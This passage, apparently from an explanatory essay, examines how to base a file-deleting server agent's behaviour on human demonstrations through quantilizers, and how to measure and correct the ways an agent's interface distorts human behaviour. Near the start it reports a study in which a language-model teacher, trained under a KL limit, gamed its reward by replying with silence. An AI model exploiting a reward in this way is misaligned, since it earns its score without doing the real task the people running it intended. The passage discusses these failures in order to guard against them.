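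Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to the copy doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. They measure distance by KL divergence, which averages how much more likely one distribution is to make its own choices than another is. In their simplest example, the agent is identical to the copy, and both have a tiny probability of taking an action the person never takes. The copy is very close to the person, yet the distance from the agent to the person is infinite. This is the same problem as the slip with no finite k, except that it comes from the model instead of the interface.

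In another experiment, a language model agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a fixed model, Mixtral, played the student. The agent earned points when the student's replies sounded positive. During training, the agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions of what a teacher would write, but only up to a fixed total for the whole conversation.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score, so mutual silence reliably earned points. Under the tighter of two limits, the agent could depart from Mixtral by up to 10 units of KL divergence, which corresponds to making a conversation about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. When another AI model compared transcripts, it preferred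 the unmodified Mixtral teacher about 85% of the time.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise a probability by a factor of at most 100, not 22,000, so it has much less room to exploit an error in the copy. But the mechanism is the same. The copy gave a little probability to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and optimization made that behaviour much more likely.

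Collecting more demonstrations helps less than one might expect, because even a very large record leaves some situations uncovered. Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised learner, that the danger comes from these situations, where the learner can't rule out much. For the server agent, one such situation might be an error message that no operator ever received.

Their proposed remedy is a copy that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the operators' behaviour. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. With high probability, such a copy never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, so the bound would apply to the person's own behaviour again. When they wrote, nobody knew how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes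 have to stop and wait for an answer.

### Which behaviour is the right reference?

One position is that the base distribution should come from an operator practised at using the agent's own interface. Deletion there is permanent and there is no column of dates, so the agent needs examples from people who have learned to cope with those conditions. An operator who has used `delete_file` for a year knows that she can't undo a mistake. People can safely delete files quickly in a file manager because they can recover them from the trash, but an agent that copied this behaviour in its own interface would have no trash to recover them from.

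This position also applies to tasks that people don't ordinarily do, such as steering the one-legged robot, for which the only human reference available is a practised player at the keyboard.

The opposing view is that only ordinary behaviour has a long enough history to show that it is safe. Over 20 years, employees discover that someone needed a deleted file, managers change the rules and the worst habits disappear. An operator who has spent a few weeks at the agent's prompt may seem competent, but she hasn't had time to meet the rare situations in which her new habits would fail. If she practised in a sandbox, she couldn't have caused real damage, so the absence of damage is little evidence that her habits are safe. On this view, a difference between the record and ordinary behaviour is a warning sign even when it looks like an improvement, because nobody knows what else has changed.

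The two positions differ partly because the first concerns which behaviour would do less harm if the agent copied it, and the second concerns how much anyone can prove. The bound needs both a low harm rate and a reason to believe the rate is low. A practised operator might have a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 at the agent's prompt, but 6,209 sessions without harm aren't enough to distinguish that from 1 in 3,000. Ordinary employees might have a well-established rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but that rate comes from a system with a trash folder and may not hold at the agent's prompt.

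The first position seems stronger for the server. The formula with k can correct for changes in how often people do something, but we can't learn from a long record at the file manager how much harm errors would do without the trash to reverse them. Where the consequences are the same in both interfaces, as they nearly are when someone looks up facts on the web, the ordinary record deserves much more weight, and a modest k would be enough to apply it to the agent's interface.

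The practised operator's weakness is lack of time, which a company can partly fix by having its staff do real work through the agent's interface. If 1,000 employees did this once a week for 50 weeks, they would complete 50,000 sessions. If no session caused serious harm and the sessions were treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the staff's harm rate would be about 1 in 17,000. The limit would then be about 1 in 1,700 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and about 1 in 170 for one with q = 0.01. These limits are much weaker than the 1 in 10,000 that the file manager's record seemed to support, but they would be based on the tools the agent will use.

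## How can the interface's effect be measured and reduced?

To find out how the agent's interface changes people's behaviour, a company could have the same employees clear similar servers in both the file manager and the agent's prompt. Comparing new recordings with old records of file-manager work would be cheaper, but the people, files and instructions might all differ. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for AI agents, has this weakness. It takes most of its human scores from earlier studies and warns that these scores don't show how people would do on its own versions of the tasks.

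### The same people in both interfaces

Suppose 100 employees take part. The company prepares two servers, A and B, with different file names but the same hidden problems: the newest backup is broken, one old file belongs to a colleague, and the accountants still need one old folder. The company randomly assigns each employee to one of four groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
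| 1 | Server A, file manager | Server B, agent's prompt |
| 2 | Server B, file manager | Server A, agent's prompt |
| 3 | Server A, agent's prompt | Server B, file manager |
| 4 | Server B, agent's prompt | Server A, file manager |

Half the employees start with each interface, so general practice at the task doesn't favour either one. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), by contrast, eight people did the tasks themselves, one-handed, before teaching them to a robot. That was a sensible way to prepare them, but a comparison of the hand and robot sessions would have favoured the robot sessions, because people had already practised the tasks.

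Random order doesn't prevent one session from influencing the next. An employee who finds the broken backup on server A will probably look for one on server B. People who had trained an AI in the bargaining games also kept up their changed behaviour afterwards. The company could leave several weeks between sessions, as researchers did in the study comparing a real car with a simulator. It could also analyse each employee's first session separately, since no earlier session could have affected it.

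Employees should first practise at the agent's prompt, on other servers, until they stop getting faster. In both sessions, they should have the same instructions and the same beliefs about whether a model will learn from what they do. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the interface with the effect of trying to teach a model.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people whose scores serve as a benchmark for AI get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. This is good advice for comparing skill, but it would require every employee to work through the agent's interface. The company also needs sessions in which employees use ordinary tools, and Inspect's human mode largely supports these.

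The task matters too. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that tests of robot controls have mostly used still objects, and it compares two controllers on both still and moving ones. The equivalent of a moving object on the server would be a disk that keeps filling while the employee works.

### Changing one thing at a time

The file manager and the agent's prompt differ in several ways, so a two-way comparison can't show which difference matters. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, dealt with a similar problem by adding a condition in between. They were testing a way to teach a robot to insert parts by pushing its arm by hand, instead of steering it with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists. Their system also had new software for controlling the arm. They therefore tested the SpaceMouse with both the old and the new software. These are the averages for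 inserting a computer memory module:

| | SpaceMouse, old software | SpaceMouse, new software | Hand guidance, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the first demonstrations | 243 s | 219 s | 182 s |
| Human interventions during training (cumulative count) | 8,780 | 5,205 | 3,325 |
| Time the trained robot took per insertion | 5.2 s | 4.07 s | 4.0 s |

Judging by the middle column, the new software seems to have produced nearly all of the robot's gain in speed, while hand guidance reduced the work for the person. Without that column, a reader might attribute the gain in speed to hand guidance.

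All of these figures come from one trained operator, who practised with both interfaces and knew which one was in use. If the operator expected hand guidance to work better, that could have affected the results. Johannsmeier and Narang say a study is needed in which several operators use the interfaces in balanced order. They also cite a 20-person study by Dall'Alba and Boriero, in which a gamepad produced shorter movements and lower forces than hand guidance but took people longer. Which interface is better therefore depends partly on what researchers measure.

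For the server, a useful middle condition would be the file manager with its trash turned off. Comparing it with the normal file manager would show the effect of permanent deletion, and comparing it with the agent's prompt would show the effect of typed commands and missing dates.

*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) comes closer to the full design. Five people secretly controlled a talking robot head through three interfaces, in random order, over 75 conversations. The first interface gave the operator video, an automatic transcript of the other person's speech, and buttons for the robot's lines. The second added only live sound, and the average pause before the robot replied fell from 6.7 seconds to 2.7. The third put the operator in a virtual-reality headset and let her speak freely in her own voice. The robot interrupted people least with this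 third interface, at about 6% of changes of speaker, compared with 18% with the first. But the third interface changed the view, the voice and the choice of words together, so the study can't separate their effects.

### Comparing outcomes

The company can use planted problems to compare how carefully people check their work in each interface, because it can see from the result whether someone noticed the problem. Counting actions would be misleading because the two interfaces record different ones. A careful glance at a file's date leaves no trace in the file manager's log, while the same check at the agent's prompt might take a `read_file` call. People would therefore look more careful at the prompt even if they had checked equally often.

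| Measure | How to compare it |
|---|---|
| Success | Space freed without deleting anything that someone needs |
| Time | Minutes until the employee finishes or gives up |
| Checks | Share of people who notice the broken backup |
| Harmful errors | Needed files deleted, with recoverable ones counted separately |
| Requests for help | Questions to colleagues, in person or by message |

Suppose that of the 100 employees, 60 either notice the broken backup in both interfaces or miss it in both, 30 notice it only in the file manager, and 10 notice it only at the agent's prompt. The prompt has then lowered the share who notice by 20 percentage points. If the interface made no difference, the 40 people whose results changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one in 450 such studies.

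*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also compared outcomes instead of actions. It tested whether AI models choose experiments as well as expert researchers do. To keep coding skill from affecting the comparison, each person or model described experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them and reported the results. The agent wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model. The study then compared how much computing time each needed to reach the same score.

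The researchers also tested whether this division of work held models back by having one model, Claude Opus 4.8, do the entire job itself, including the coding. It did about three times as many training runs as when it worked through the coding agent, but scored its work about half as often. Even so, its efficiency changed little, from 0.84 to 0.80 times that of the best experts. Very different actions can therefore lead to similar outcomes, which matters if another agent will copy the actions.

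The two measured efficiencies were close, but the divided arrangement could plausibly have been anywhere from 31% less efficient to 67% more efficient than the undivided one. The check also involved only a model. The 24 experts always worked through the coding agent, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen different experiments if they had written their own code. Testing that would be expensive, since an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average.

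Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as their standard. That suits a test of skill, but a company studying carefulness also needs to know about its careless employees. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting how much people vary, running a small pilot first, and keeping members of the research team out of the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests, also calls for reporting people's qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

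The company should keep failed sessions in the analysis. METR (2026) left failures out of its estimates of how long tasks take people, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the company's study, the interface could cause some of the failures. If an employee gives up because she can't tell which files are old, leaving out her session would make the interface look better than it is.

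Raters who don't know which interface an employee used should judge the results. A full trash folder would reveal the interface, so the company should first reduce each session to a list of the files kept and deleted. Raters can then judge whether the employee chose well, and someone else can count the permanently deleted files. Recording both interfaces in a common format isn't enough to hide the difference, because a mouse drag would still look different from a `delete_file` call. Saab (2026), in *New in Agentic Eval*, announces software from the research company Prolific that stores human and agent sessions in one such format.

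People can also guess what researchers try to hide. Miniota and colleagues let people believe the robot was working by itself, but 42% suspected a human controlled the virtual-reality version, often because of its natural voice. The company could ask its raters to guess which interface each session used. If they are right much more than half the time, they may be judging the interface instead of the work.

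### Reweighting the record

Once the company knows how behaviour differs, it can try to correct the recordings it already has. For each kind of session b, it calculates a weight:

w(b) = share of b in ordinary behaviour / share of b in interface behaviour

Sessions that the interface makes too rare get a weight above 1, and sessions that it makes too common get a weight below 1. During training, a session with a weight of 2 counts as two sessions. Suppose the matched study gives these results:

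| Kind of session | File manager | Agent's prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the newest backup, then deletes the older ones | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Deletes the older backups without checking | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Deletes only logs and temporary files | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Moves old backups to cheaper storage | 10% | 0% | None |

In a record of 1,000 sessions at the prompt, weighting makes the 200 checked deletions count as 400, the 200 unchecked ones as 100, and the 600 other sessions as 400. Unchecked deletions then make up 100 of 900, or 11.1% of the weighted record. Before weighting, they filled the top fifth of the ranking, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would always have skipped the check. After weighting, it would skip the check 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the record matched ordinary behaviour.

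The remaining difference comes from the last row. Nobody at the prompt moved backups to cheaper storage, because the agent has no tool for it. The company has no such sessions to weight more heavily, so it would need to add a tool and make new recordings.

Weighting also makes a record less informative, because a few sessions count for more than the rest. A standard estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted sessions, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 725 here instead of 1,000. The weights may also be unreliable. If 4 people in 100 do something in the file manager and 1 in 100 does it at the prompt, its weight is 4, but one more person at the prompt would have made it 2.

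Reweighting also assumes that sessions of the same kind are alike in both interfaces. If people at the prompt guess a file's age from its name, doubling the weight of their sessions also doubles the weight of those guesses. And if permanent deletion has made people check more often, reweighting will reduce the checking to a level that was safe only with a trash folder.

Rare harms are the biggest problem for reweighting. The earlier rates of serious loss were 1 in 1,000,000 sessions in the file manager and 1 in 10,000 at the prompt. At those rates, the company would almost certainly see no losses in a study with 100 sessions in each interface, so it couldn't calculate a weight. To see ten losses in each, it would need about 100,000 sessions at the prompt and 10 million in the file manager. For the same reason, it can't measure the factor k for such actions.

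Near misses are more common than actual harm and can partly stand in for it. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses how often safety drivers had to intervene while 25 people drove vehicles remotely for about 14,300 km. The company could keep a copy of every deleted file and count how often someone turned out to need one. If this happened in 50 of 10,000 sessions at the prompt and 10 of 10,000 in the file manager, the prompt would look five times as dangerous. But the true ratio could be higher, because people using the file manager can retrieve files from the trash themselves. The company would have to keep the copies secret until afterwards, or people might take less care.

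### Improving the interface

The company could also reduce the difference before it records anything. Each way of doing so has a cost.

| Remedy | On the server | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Paid work at the prompt before recording starts | Wages, and new habits |
| Friendlier view | A window that shows dates and owners, with the same commands | The agent must receive the same information |
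| Confirmation | A question before each deletion | More steps, which people may learn to click through |
| Undo | Deleted files stay on another disk for a month | Storage |
| Larger actions | One call that deletes a list of files | A single slip can do more damage |
| The agent's view only | No information from outside the interface | Less of the knowledge that made human examples useful |

The amount of practice people need depends on what the company wants to improve. In remote driving, safety drivers had to intervene much more often during a remote driver's first 200 km than later. But *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) reports that abrupt steering, braking and acceleration kept decreasing up to about 600 km, which would take about 20 hours at an average of 30 km/h. Training for the specific driving conditions also helped, which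 suggests that employees should practise on servers like the ones they will clear.

A friendlier view saves time, but if it shows dates and the agent's text doesn't, the agent can't see the reasons for people's choices. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which beginners steered a robot hand while seeing different pictures of it. In a mug-placing task, one group's demonstrations ranked worst among the beginner groups when the trained model received a 3D scan of the scene, but best when it received only key points on the hand and object. The researchers conclude that designers should choose the person's view and the model's input together.

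Confirmation works best if it is rare and specific. Forty identical questions about forty old files would soon become routine, but a warning that a file is the only working backup might make someone stop. Undo protects people if they notice a mistake within the month. It also protects them from the agent, if the agent keeps the same tool. The deleted files must go to another disk, because moving them to a trash folder on the full disk would free no space.

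Larger actions make work faster and let people concentrate on the important decisions, but leave the smaller ones to software. Sequeira, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Discovering Social Interaction Strategies for Robots from Restricted-Perception Wizard-of-Oz Studies* for a robot tutor that played a city-building game with pairs of students. A human expert chose what the robot should say and when, while a program chose its moves in the game. The recordings therefore contain the expert's teaching decisions but don't show how the expert would have played.

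### Limiting people to what the agent sees

In a Wizard-of-Oz study like these two, a hidden person controls a machine that others may believe works by itself. The operator usually sees and hears more than the machine can. *Ghost-in-the-Machine reveals human social signals for human–robot interaction* (Loth, Jettka and colleagues, 2015) cites a finding that operators had unfiltered video and sound in more than 80% of such studies.

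Sequeira and colleagues instead gave their expert only what the robot's own software could detect, such as facial expressions, a few spoken keywords and the state of the game. The data, from sessions with 56 students, was still hard to learn from. In about 90% of the examples the expert did nothing, and the expert sometimes made different choices from the same readings. The sensors were noisy, and the researchers couldn't tell which readings the expert had used. Restricting the screen also couldn't remove the expert's knowledge of the lesson's purpose or ability to guess what might confuse a beginner.

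The restriction didn't seem to make the robot less likeable. In later sessions, 78 students rated its likeability at 4.46 out of 5 with a restricted expert, 4.56 with an unrestricted one and 4.23 when the robot acted by itself. But these ratings don't show whether the restricted expert made the same decisions as an unrestricted one would.

Loth and colleagues came closer to testing that. They had 31 people act as a robot bartender, using lights, arrows and text instead of video. People mostly decided to acknowledge a customer when the display showed someone close to the bar and facing it, the same two signals that earlier research with natural scenes had identified. The restricted interface preserved which signals people used, but not how quickly they acted on them. With no time limit, they took an average of 18 seconds over the turn in which they responded, and a customer at a real bar might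 have given up by then.

On the server, hiding what the employee knows would be hard and often unwise. The company could recruit someone who doesn't attend the weekly meeting, but that person might delete files from a project that is still running. Giving the agent more information would usually be better. For example, `list_files` could show each file's date, owner and project status. The employee could then make her usual decision based on information the agent can also see.
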